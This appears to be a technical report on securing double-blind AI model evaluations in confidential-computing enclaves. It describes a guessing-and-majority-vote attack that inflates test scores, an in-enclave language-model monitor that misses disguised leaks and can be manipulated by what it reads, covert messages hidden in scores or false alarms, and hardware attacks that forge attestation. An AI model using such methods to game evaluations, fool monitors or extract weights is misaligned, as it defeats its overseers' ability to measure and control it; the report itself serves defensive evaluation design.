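Scores themselves can reveal what a test covers. An owner could remove everything its model knew about half of a list of 1,024 subjects and check whether the score fell. If the test covered one subject on the list, ten such runs would identify it.

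### Repeated scores and the Ladder mechanism

Repeated testing also makes the best score misleading. If a model would get 70% of all possible questions right, its score on a random 1,000 of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If an owner tested 27 equally good versions and the errors in their scores were independent, the highest score would average about 3 points too high.

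A dishonest owner can do much better. Suppose the test consists of n yes/no questions. The owner submits k models that answer each question according to a hash of its text, which amounts to guessing. It then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and combines them all into a final model that takes a majority vote. The expected accuracy of that model is about

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 questions, 100 guessing models give a final score of about 60%, and 1,000 give about 79%. The owner never sees a question, and the final model knows nothing about the subject.

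Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder mechanism in 2015 to stop this kind of attack on machine-learning competitions. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 5 percentage points.
2. A program scores each new submission and compares it with the best score released so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the program rounds it to a multiple of the step and releases it.
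4. Otherwise, the program repeats the old best score.

In the example above, only about one guessing model in a thousand would beat 50% by 5 points. The owner would usually see the same number repeatedly and couldn't tell which guesses to reverse.

Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the error in the best score is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 27 submissions (k) and 1,000 questions (n), that expression is 0.22, or 22 percentage points, before multiplying by the constant. The guarantee is too loose to be much use for a test this size, although the mechanism should do considerably better in practice.

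The Ladder has a more serious drawback for safety testing, because it never reports that a model has become worse. If a lower score means a safer model, the organiser would set the Ladder to treat lower scores as better, and a newly dangerous version would still show its predecessor's low score. The enclave should therefore send the exact score to the evaluator and only the Ladder score to the owner.

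### The price of adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much an output can depend on any one question. Let D and D′ be two tests that differ in a single question, and let A be the program that releases the score. A satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, replacing one question can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7.

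The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution. Changing one question out of n moves the score by at most 1/n, so the noise needs a scale of 1/(nε). For 1,000 questions and ε = 1, that is 0.1 percentage points. If the evaluator releases several scores from the same test, the simplest way to keep the same total protection is to divide ε among them, which makes each score noisier.

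| Scores released | Standard deviation of the noise | Total error, for a model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 points | 1.46 points |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 27 | 3.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 14 points |

The total error includes the 1.4 points from using only 1,000 questions. For one score, the noise barely increases the total error, so the evaluator might as well add it. By 27 scores, the noise exceeds the sampling error, and by 100 the scores are nearly useless. More careful accounting reduces the noise for long series of scores, but the evaluator still has to limit their number.

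However, this protects individual questions but not what they have in common. If all 1,000 questions concern one virus, the noise will not hide that. It also will not hide the model's width, which does not depend on the questions.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | Main benefit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output format | Puts a firm upper limit on the bits released | Hidden code can put a message in the permitted digits |
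| Rounding | Removes the digits that are easiest to misuse | Repeated runs can recover them, and small real changes disappear |
| Query budget | Limits copying and repeated-score attacks | Several evaluators can pool their answers |
| Delayed release | Stops the owner from tuning its next version to the score, and hides the running time | The information still arrives, and an urgent warning arrives late |
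| Human review | Can catch problems that no rule anticipated | The reviewer sees the secrets, and cannot see a message hidden in plausible scores |
| Language model as reviewer | Can check transcripts without showing them to a person | It misses some disguised leaks, and the text it reads can manipulate it |

The fixed format should come first, because a short public program can enforce it and both sides can read that program. Rounding scores to the nearest point loses little useful precision on a 1,000-question test, since the sampling error is already larger than the rounding error.

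Query budgets are easier to enforce in an enclave than on a public API, where an attacker can open many accounts. But Carlini and colleagues note that a budget set just below the number of queries an attacker needs to find the model's width would itself reveal that width. The parties should therefore choose the budget without reference to the model.

Human review of transcripts before release is difficult in a double-blind test. The owner's staff would see the evaluator's questions, while the evaluator's staff would see the material the owner wants to keep from them. A neutral reviewer avoids both problems, but both sides would have to trust that person with their secrets, and they wanted the enclave to replace a trusted third party.

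#### A reviewer inside the enclave

The *Trusted Model Environment* system puts two extra language models in the enclave. A monitor checks each answer for anything on a list of protected items. If it finds something, a paraphraser rewrites the answer without it. The researchers also trained the answering model to resist attempts to extract the protected items, then attacked it with prompts optimised to make it reveal those items.

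Ministral-8B, one of the three models tested, at first leaked protected information in every answer to these prompts. The extra training reduced that share to 20%, and the monitor and paraphraser reduced it to 3%. Another model, gemma-2-9b, still leaked in 5% of cases when prompts asked it to describe or spell out the items indirectly.

These are good results for small models, but they may be too favourable. Qwen3-8B was both the monitor and the judge of whether indirect leaks remained, so the judge probably missed some of the same leaks as the monitor. The system also had a list of names and similar details to protect. An owner would find it much harder to list everything about its model's reasoning that a competitor could use.

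The model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer, while checking an answer took 8.6 seconds and rewriting one took another 29.4 seconds. Checking 20,000 answers one at a time would take about two days, but batching is faster.

If the reviewer model's weights are public, both sides can inspect it, but either side can also practise fooling it in private. If one side supplies a secret model, that model could raise false alarms in a pattern that carries a message. The parties could use several reviewers from different developers and release only what most of them approve. The enclave should then report only the majority decision, since each reviewer's vote would be another channel for leaking information.

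### When the evaluator needs to read the transcripts

A single score is the safest output, but it is often not enough to interpret a result. A model can score badly because it lacks the knowledge, it refused to answer, or the harness cut off its replies. It may also have recognised the test.

The Gemini pilot hid the test from the model's owner, Google DeepMind, but did not prevent the evaluator from collecting the model's answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The diagram that Trask and colleagues published shows only aggregate metrics leaving the enclave, but according to their text, staff of AVERI, the nonprofit that carried out one of the tests, decrypted the model's outputs and graded them. Google DeepMind conceded little by allowing this,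 because anyone could already query the model through a public API, but the owner of an unreleased model would concede much more.

A random sample of transcripts would give the evaluator much of what it needs. If a fault affects 5% of the answers, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one example. Sixty transcripts are only 0.3% of the 20,000 answers in the example above, too few to teach a rival's model much, though they might help bring out an ability it already has. The enclave should choose them at random after the run, so neither side can influence the selection. An internal reviewer could check all 60 for the owner's secrets in under nine minutes, and the evaluator could have the right to a second sample if the first revealed a fault.

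When rival states test a model for weapons knowledge, releasing even 60 transcripts may be too many, because a correct answer contains the dangerous knowledge. The parties could restrict the sample to questions the model got wrong, which would still include most refusals, cut-off replies and deliberate underperformance.

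## Guarding against the party that hosts the hardware

Controls on the output are useless if somebody can read the enclave's memory directly. The host is best placed to try, because it has the machine on its premises and can take its time. A commercial cloud provider has good reason not to try. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business. A rival that hosts the machine itself has no cloud customers to lose. The parts for an attack can cost under $200, far less than a frontier model's weights are worth.

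### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against an attacker who can open the server. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to an attack called TEE.fail, says the company plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the same research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". Both companies leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre, which does not help when that party is the suspected attacker.

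AMD does address some physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD still released updates in December 2025 as an extra precaution. In a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, Wilke describes another attack, in which brief access to the memory modules was enough to forge AMD's attestation reports. For attacks of this kind, AMD offers new firmware in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* and recommends memory modules with locked configuration data. Anyone buying a server for an evaluation should order such modules, but neither they nor the firmware change how the processor encrypts memory.

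### Why the memory is vulnerable

An enclave's processor encrypts each block of memory by a fixed rule:

C = E(K, a, P)

Here P is the contents, a is the address, K is the enclave's key, and C is the scrambled block sent to the memory chips. Nothing else affects the result, so writing the same contents to the same address always produces the same scrambled block. An interposer, a small device placed between the processor and a memory module, can record these blocks. An attacker who knows the scrambled form of a few expected values can recognise them later.

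This method is poorly suited to stealing weights because the encryption handles 16 bytes at a time. Each block can hold eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to catalogue. The method works better on cryptographic keys, because calculating a signature can draw repeatedly on a small set of values. Researchers have therefore targeted the keys used to sign attestation reports. With such a key, a dishonest host can forge a report and persuade the owner to send the weights.

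The processor also has no guarantee of freshness, meaning it can't check whether a block is current. If an attacker prevents an update from reaching the memory, the old block stays there and decrypts without error.

Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had both protections. They included a version number, n, that changed with every write:

C = E(K, a, n, P)

Each block of memory was encrypted with a version number, so equal contents looked different each time they were written. A tree of checksums proved that each version number was the latest. The tree gets deeper as the memory grows. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches at each node, 512 MB of memory needs 8 levels and 1 TB needs 12. Each read may require checking several levels, which takes time.

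*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so they will have this weakness for as long as they are in use.

### The published attacks compared

Researchers published four interposer attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026. The table compares them with two recent software attacks. It draws on Keysight (2025), Chuang and colleagues, De Meulemeester and colleagues, and The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity*.

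| Attack | Access and cost | Hardware affected | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical; about $1,000 and under 45 minutes | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A key for forging Intel's attestation reports | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical; under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Contents of SGX enclaves, and false attestation on AMD | Intel: out of scope |
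| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical; under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel's attestation key from a fully updated machine, and signing keys from an AMD enclave | Both: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software; $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, another enclave's memory and a forged measurement | Researchers informed both companies before publication |
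| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP, shown on Zen 5 | Reading and changing an enclave's memory, and a forged measurement | Firmware dated August 12, with a platform update planned for December |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Processor register contents, including a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 12, with a platform update planned for November |

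SGX is Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. An evaluation on current hardware would use TDX or SEV-SNP with DDR5, so the last four rows matter most.

The price of such equipment is no longer an obstacle. Earlier work put it at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy and assemble.

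DDRop is probably the hardest of the physical attacks to notice. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory, but DDRop uses a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Once the board is in place, the attacker needs only software. A technician could therefore install it months before the evaluation, and guards who arrived with the weights would see nothing unusual.

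On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another party's confidential virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored it, without changing the machine's attestation status. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they showed this only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. The parties should therefore insist on the stricter cryptographic integrity mode.

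The stricter mode does not prevent the forged measurement. In that version of the attack, the host starts a virtual machine with a back door and overwrites its launch measurement with that of the agreed image. Both parties then receive a report with the right reference value and a genuine signature. The host has not stolen a key, so there is no key to revoke.

#### Software attacks by the host

Seals on the case don't stop Mior, because the host only needs to control the server's start-up firmware (the BIOS), its hypervisor and an attached device. An AI server has many suitable devices. XCA switched on debugging in a confidential virtual machine and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. The attack also worked with ciphertext hiding, an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. The team tested only one processor, a Zen 5, and thinks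 Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) had already broken SEV-SNP in a similar way in *FABRICKED*, and AMD's fix for that flaw did not cover Mior. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the earlier flaw at just 5.9 out of 10 and mentions only a risk to integrity. But Schlüter and colleagues could read the victim's memory as well as change it, so the parties should read the research and not rely on a severity score.

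Skyfall is a more limited attack. To get the disk-encryption key, the researchers changed the victim's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the processor's registers. A real host could not change the attested kernel, so it would have to step through the program until the key appeared. The team says this is possible with an existing technique.

A flaw in older AMD processors may be impossible to repair. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root seed from an EPYC Milan, a Zen 3 chip. Someone with this seed could calculate the chip's signing key for any firmware version, including a patched one. Checking for a minimum firmware version would then no longer protect the parties, so they should avoid Zen 3 processors.

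The problem affects Intel as well as AMD. In August 2026, Intel (2026) issued updates for high-severity flaws in the TDX Module, one of which could give a privileged attacker access to protected information. In January, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed in *StackWarp* that a host could take control of programs inside enclaves on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. The schedule should therefore leave time to install late updates and agree on new reference values.

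#### Watching without reading

A host can also learn secrets by observing which parts of memory a program uses, even if it can't read their contents. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from these access patterns. Intel says software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* calls such side channels known and out of scope, and likewise recommends constant-time algorithms, whose timing does not depend on the secret data.

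In a model evaluation, the tokenizer is an obvious target. It splits text into tokens by looking up pieces of the text in a table, usually on the processor, so the order of its lookups depends on the question. The evaluator could avoid the problem by converting its questions to token numbers on its own machines and uploading only those numbers. However, it would need a copy of the owner's tokenizer, and the enclave would still have to convert the model's answers back into text before most scoring programs could use them.

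### How a stolen processor key defeats GPU attestation

The enclave's check of its own GPU protects the parties only if the processor's report is genuine. A host could get around it as follows:

1. It extracts an attestation key from one genuine Intel processor.
2. It starts an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine and uses the key to sign a report saying that the agreed image is running in an enclave.
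3. It passes the verifier's nonce to a genuine confidential GPU in another computer and returns that GPU's report.
4. The verifier accepts both reports, and the parties send their keys to a machine whose memory the host can read.

Using two applications built on dstack, Phala's enclave software, Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running the work without any protection. A host can do this without breaking the GPU or stealing a key from Nvidia. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's confidential computing uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

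Guarding the evaluation machine is not enough, because the key could come from any processor of a suitable type that the host once had to itself for 15 minutes, perhaps years earlier and in another country. The parties therefore need to check which chip signed the report as well as whether the signature is valid.

#### Attacks on the GPU itself

No published attack seems to have broken Nvidia's confidential mode from the GPU side. The nearest results use Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The Hacker News' *hardware security* page covers two recent examples. GPUBreach (April 2026) gained full control of the host computer, and GPUThor (August 2026) defeated the error correction that Nvidia recommends as a defence.

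Both attacks worked on cards with GDDR6 memory, and the four that GPUThor broke were workstation models without a confidential mode. The H100 and B200 instead have memory stacked next to the processor inside the same package. This leaves no slot for a cheap interposer, but the data in this memory is unencrypted, so a well-equipped state laboratory might be able to reach it. The unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs are easier to reach, so a model that needs several GPUs should run on Blackwell if a rival hosts the machine.

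The evaluation's own software may pose a greater Rowhammer risk than the host. GPUThor requires only permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU. The owner's hidden inference code has that permission, and the evaluator's code may have it too. The researchers advise monitoring the memory's error counters and restricting untrusted programs. The public part of the enclave's software could read those counters and stop the run if errors suddenly increased.

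### What a dishonest host could gain

A model owner that hosts the machine could use a forged attestation report to get the key that decrypts the test. It could then read every question, train later models on them, and sign any score it liked. The evaluator might never find out, because everything it received would look valid.

An evaluator that hosts the machine could use the same forged report to obtain the weights, which would give it a working copy of the model without having to finish the evaluation. It could also publish a false score to embarrass its rival, although an owner with its own copy of the model could at least dispute the result.

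If no third party is acceptable to both companies as a host, the model's owner should host the machine, because a leaked test is easier to replace than stolen weights. The evaluator should send staff to watch and bring only questions it is willing to have leaked, which may rule out a test of weapons knowledge.

Running the evaluation at two sites with different hosts would help expose a fake score, since the results should roughly agree. But *Physical integrity* points out that each extra host that holds a secret is another place it could leak from. The parties could limit this risk by repeating only a less sensitive part of the test. They would still have to send the weights to both sites, so the model's owner might reasonably refuse unless it hosted the second site itself.

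### Securing the site

| Defence | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral site | Prevents either party from being alone with the machine | The neutral host may favour one side or receive a secret legal order |
| Guards from both sides | Stop anyone from opening the server during the run | Software attacks, and devices installed earlier |
| Seals from both sides | Show that someone has opened the case | Discovery may come after the theft |
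| Cameras | Let both parties watch from a distance and keep a record | Blind spots, and staff who are slow to react |
| Tamper-detecting enclosure | Cuts the power or erases keys when someone breaks in | Openings for cables and cooling, and trust in whoever built it |
| Register of known chips | Rejects reports signed with keys from other machines | Attacks on the registered machine itself |
| Single-tenant machine | Keeps other customers' programs off the hardware | Everything the host can do |
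| Destruction after use | Prevents anyone from studying the chips later | Anything the host copied during the run |

Seals and camera recordings protect the score better than they protect the weights. If the parties find a broken seal after the run, they can throw out the result and start again, but the owner can't recover a stolen model, so the owner also needs a way to interrupt an attack. The simplest is an alarm that cuts the server's power, which erases the memory keys. Either side could abuse such an alarm to stop a test that was going badly, so the parties should treat an alarm like any other interrupted run and record who triggered it.

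Tamper-detecting enclosures are common for small devices, such as the modules that hold banks' cryptographic keys. Drilling through the casing breaks a fine mesh of wires, which makes the device erase its secrets. A server with eight GPUs is harder to enclose this way, because it gives off many kilowatts of heat and needs large openings for air or liquid cooling. A sealed cage around the rack, with sensors on the doors and panels, is more realistic.

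Chip makers are also working on tamper protection, but not yet in a form that solves this problem. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. This appears to be for its Versal line, not for the EPYC processors used in confidential servers, and it would do little against an interposer, which sits outside the chip.

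#### Commercial data centres

The most practical neutral site for two companies is a commercial cloud that neither owns. *Physical integrity* describes a Google data centre with armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An attacker using an interposer there would have to smuggle in equipment, install it on the right server and retrieve the data, and several people would be likely to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways around such security: a dishonest technician, a device planted during delivery, or access ordered by the authorities.

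The last of these matters most to a foreign state. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell anyone. *Physical integrity* argues that an authority with this kind of power could work through the cloud company's lawyers without sending anybody to the site. It is less certain how much the authority would get, because the company would still have to break the enclave or tamper with the software around it. Even so, neither a Chinese developer using an American cloud nor an American developer using a Chinese one should treat the host as neutral.

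### Proving which machine is answering

An attestation report from a Google confidential virtual machine does not show that the machine belongs to Google. According to *Physical integrity*, anyone with suitable Intel hardware can download Google's published firmware, start it in a basement and get a report that looks the same. The essay describes several ways to fill this gap:

- **Microsoft Azure** signs a statement that the machine is running in its cloud. However, Intel's launch measurement then covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, and outsiders can't confirm that this layer matches the published source code.
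- **Amazon's Nitro** puts the operator's identity and the software measurement in one signed document. It has no memory encryption, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.
- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement** lets any operator sign an identifier that already appears in every TDX report, and so vouch that it controls that processor. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced nothing similar.
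- **Proof of Cloud**, an alliance of enclave users, sends people to check that a given processor is where its operator says it is. This is slow, and the public register of checked machines could not yet be searched.

All of these depend on an honest witness. In the Gemini pilot, a statement from Google that the machine was in its own data centre would not have reassured a suspicious evaluator, since Google also owned the model.

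Measuring how quickly a machine replies gives a rough check without a witness. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time t comes from at most

d = ct / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that the responder is within 1,500 kilometres. It also locates whoever holds the signing key, which could be a copy on an ordinary computer next door. Timing can expose a key in a distant country but can't distinguish a guarded room from the one beside it.

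For a single evaluation, a private register of approved chips is better than any of these schemes. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in a secure place. Staff from both sides can stand next to the server, request a report from it directly and write down the chip's identifier. They then reject reports from every other chip, which makes a key stolen from another processor useless and also protects them from diversion to another enclave. However, the register would not expose an interposer already inside the approved server.

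### A joint procedure for one server

Two parties that distrust each other and the host could combine these measures in the following order:

1. They buy several identical servers and choose one at random on the day. This makes it harder to prepare a particular machine, though it does not rule out chips altered before delivery.
2. Technicians from both sides open the server and compare its memory modules and slots with those of a spare.
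3. They install the BIOS and hypervisor themselves from files that both have approved. In an ordinary cloud the provider controls this software, so they would need a bare-metal machine, meaning a whole physical server without the provider's own hypervisor.
4. They disconnect the remote management port, which lets administrators control a server even when its operating system is off. The Hacker News reports a scan that found 24,650 such interfaces on the public internet revealing password data before login.
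5. On an Intel machine, they reset the attestation identity and record the new one. Operator endorsements of the old identity become invalid, and so does any report forged under it if the parties accept only the new identity.
6. They close and seal the case, and guards from both sides stay until the run ends.
7. They check the seals before either side accepts the score.

The parties can take most of these steps in a day, and two companies could reasonably leave out the guards if they use a reputable commercial site. Rival states probably need all the steps, since each has to assume that the other's intelligence service will try to tamper with the hardware. Even then, the BIOS would contain code that only its maker can fully inspect, and a skilled technician might hide a device that the other side's inspector doesn't recognise.

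Finally, the parties must decide whether to destroy the server. The memory keys and the weights in the GPUs disappear when the power goes off, so destruction mainly protects against recovery of data left on disks and later extraction of the keys that sign reports. A thief with those keys could sign a different score and backdate it, but a result already in a public log would contradict the forgery. Two companies can therefore wipe or shred the disks and return the rest of the server. States testing for weapons knowledge may prefer to destroy the processors and GPUs too, or to keep them in a jointly sealed store. Destroying them could cost several hundred thousand dollars for an eight-GPU server.

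## Deciding whether the chip maker can be trusted

Guards, seals and a neutral site protect the parties from the host, but they do little against the chip maker, which holds the keys that certify an enclave as genuine. If one state has legal power over the chip maker, its rival needs to know what the maker could do and whether anyone would notice.

### What a vendor could do

| Action | What it would achieve | Could a verifier notice? |
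|---|---|---|
| Certify a false chip | An ordinary server passes for an enclave | Not from the report, but a register of chips that both sides have seen would exclude it |
| Sign altered firmware | The enclave leaks memory or uses predictable keys | Only by comparing the installed files with other customers' copies |
| Keep copies of a chip's keys | Somebody else can sign reports in that chip's name | No |
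| Refuse or revoke certificates | The test cannot start, or its result loses its standing | Yes, immediately, though not the motive |
| Answer falsely from a verification service | A forged report passes, or a good one fails | Yes, if the verifier repeats the check itself |

Firmware altered by AMD would be hard to detect. A chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so a machine cannot misreport the version it runs, as Trask and colleagues point out. This restrains the host but not AMD. The key does not depend on the firmware's contents, so AMD could sign a special build for one server under the current version number, and the server's reports would look the same as honest ones. The parties could copy the firmware out of the server and compare it with the firmware on a spare bought anonymously in another country, but this would miss a change in the silicon.

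Vendors probably hold copies of keys, or something equivalent. AMD issues certificates for firmware versions that did not exist when it sold the chip, and to calculate the matching public key it needs the chip's secret or a value derived from it. Intel has said that it keeps one of the two root secrets it puts into each processor with SGX. These copies have a legitimate purpose, since without them a patched machine could not get a new certificate. But a government that obtained them, by court order or by theft, could sign a report that appears to come from a chip on the parties' own register. The copies are less useful if both sides installed the server's software themselves and guard it, because nothing on the machine would use them.

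### An accidental master key

In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could make its processors accept forged microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, let outsiders change microcode, which only AMD was supposed to be able to do.

A processor should load a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. AMD's chips condensed each update to a short value and checked the signature on that value. For the condensing step AMD used CMAC, a function meant for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. Leaving out a small adjustment to the last block, CMAC works through the update like this:

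sᵢ = E(K, sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the i-th block of the update, sᵢ is the running value, K is the key, E encrypts, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Anyone who knows K can write whatever they like and then insert one correcting block

bⱼ = D(K, t) ⊕ sⱼ₋₁

where D decrypts. This sets the running value to any t they choose. If t is the value that a genuine update had reached at the same point, and the remaining blocks are the same, both updates end with the same value. AMD's real signature then fits the forgery. A proper hash function has no key that would allow this.

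Every processor had to contain the key K to verify microcode signatures, so extracting K from one chip compromised all the others that used it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's report that the key found in an old Zen 1 chip was an example key from a public US standards document, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. The researchers also created new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's own.

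Their demonstration update made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time, according to Heise's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, which anybody would notice. A serious attacker would make it return predictable numbers that look random, and no statistical test would reveal the change. A confidential virtual machine has few other sources of randomness that the host cannot influence, so an attacker who could predict the numbers might reconstruct the enclave's private key and decrypt a recorded upload of the weights.

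AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, 83 days after Google's report, and the two companies announced the flaw in February 2025. Until the fix, an attacked machine could have passed all of a verifier's checks. AMD confirms that the flaw could compromise an SEV-SNP guest's confidentiality and integrity, and says a guest can now check the attestation report for the fix. AMD's bulletin did not list Zen 5 as affected until April 2025, so for two months a careful evaluator with a new Zen 5 server could have thought the server was safe.

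Nothing suggests that AMD chose the example key deliberately. But an outsider cannot tell carelessness from a planted weakness by looking at the chip, and both have the same consequences. Software distributors are in a poor position to detect either. Red Hat acknowledges in *CVE-2024-56161* that it has very little or no visibility into such files and mostly passes them on.

### Nvidia between two governments

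Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the leading makers of confidential processors and GPUs, are all American. Moving to another supplier is difficult. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain dominated by a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip intended for the Chinese market, and demanded documents on "backdoor safety risks", including remote tracking and shutdown (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, relied mainly on what Americans had said. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Quartz's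 *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* adds that the regulator cited the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. These statements and the bill are evidence of American intentions more than of a backdoor in any chip.

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that Nvidia's chips contain any of the three. It argues that any secret control is a weakness that hackers will eventually find, and cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. This argument is sound, but the denial does not cover the powers in the table above. Nvidia openly holds the keys that certify its GPUs and sign their firmware, and it could misuse them without a backdoor in the hardware.

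#### Location checks in late 2026

The American proposals differ in how much control they would give over chips. In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would make chips report their location and refuse to start without a valid licence. The Chip Security Act is milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft did not mandate kill switches and
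 prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic inspections would satisfy that requirement.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the same article, Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately agreed they could build the tracking, although the company's trade association had called it "potentially infeasible". An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation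 to rein in chip sales* (2026) estimated a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced at the end of November that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Reporting a chip's location does not reveal the contents of an enclave. However, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an earlier version of this technology that used the GPU's confidential-computing features. If the current tool does too, the system used to verify an evaluation will also be used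 to enforce American export policy, and a foreign state could reasonably worry about what a later update might add.

Export rules also limit where the parties can run a test. Martin notes that Nvidia is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers, which cover places including Malaysia and Singapore. A Chinese developer planning to test its model on a server in Singapore should find out early whether the host needs a licence.

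Inside China, the obstacle is partly Chinese policy. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. China had let several large internet companies buy about 10,000 each. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) mentions cybersecurity concerns among the reasons for the limits. The newer Blackwell chips fall under US export controls, so a legal test in China would probably use H200s. The links between H200s are unencrypted, which would expose a model too large for one GPU.

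### Is a vendor's reputation enough?

Nvidia has a lot to lose if it is caught issuing a false certificate. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had ordered more than three million of its less powerful cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. One proven case could end that business and frighten customers elsewhere. Many engineers would also have to keep the secret. A government with a secret way into enclaves would lose that access if anyone discovered it, so it would probably not use it on an ordinary model test.

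This argument is convincing for two companies in one country, because neither is likely to have the influence to corrupt Nvidia and both could sue. It has three weaknesses when the rivals are states.

A government can order a chip maker to cooperate and forbid it to disclose the order. The company's reputation suffers only if the cooperation becomes public, and altering one certificate for one server leaves little evidence. In the AMD case, a government that found the example key would not have needed the company's help.

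Political pressure on the vendor is also public. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, telling Huang on 3 December that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable." A Chinese official would have good reason to take that literally. American officials have doubts about Nvidia too. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang admitted that computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules. It also reports that senators of both parties questioned him about a relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence.

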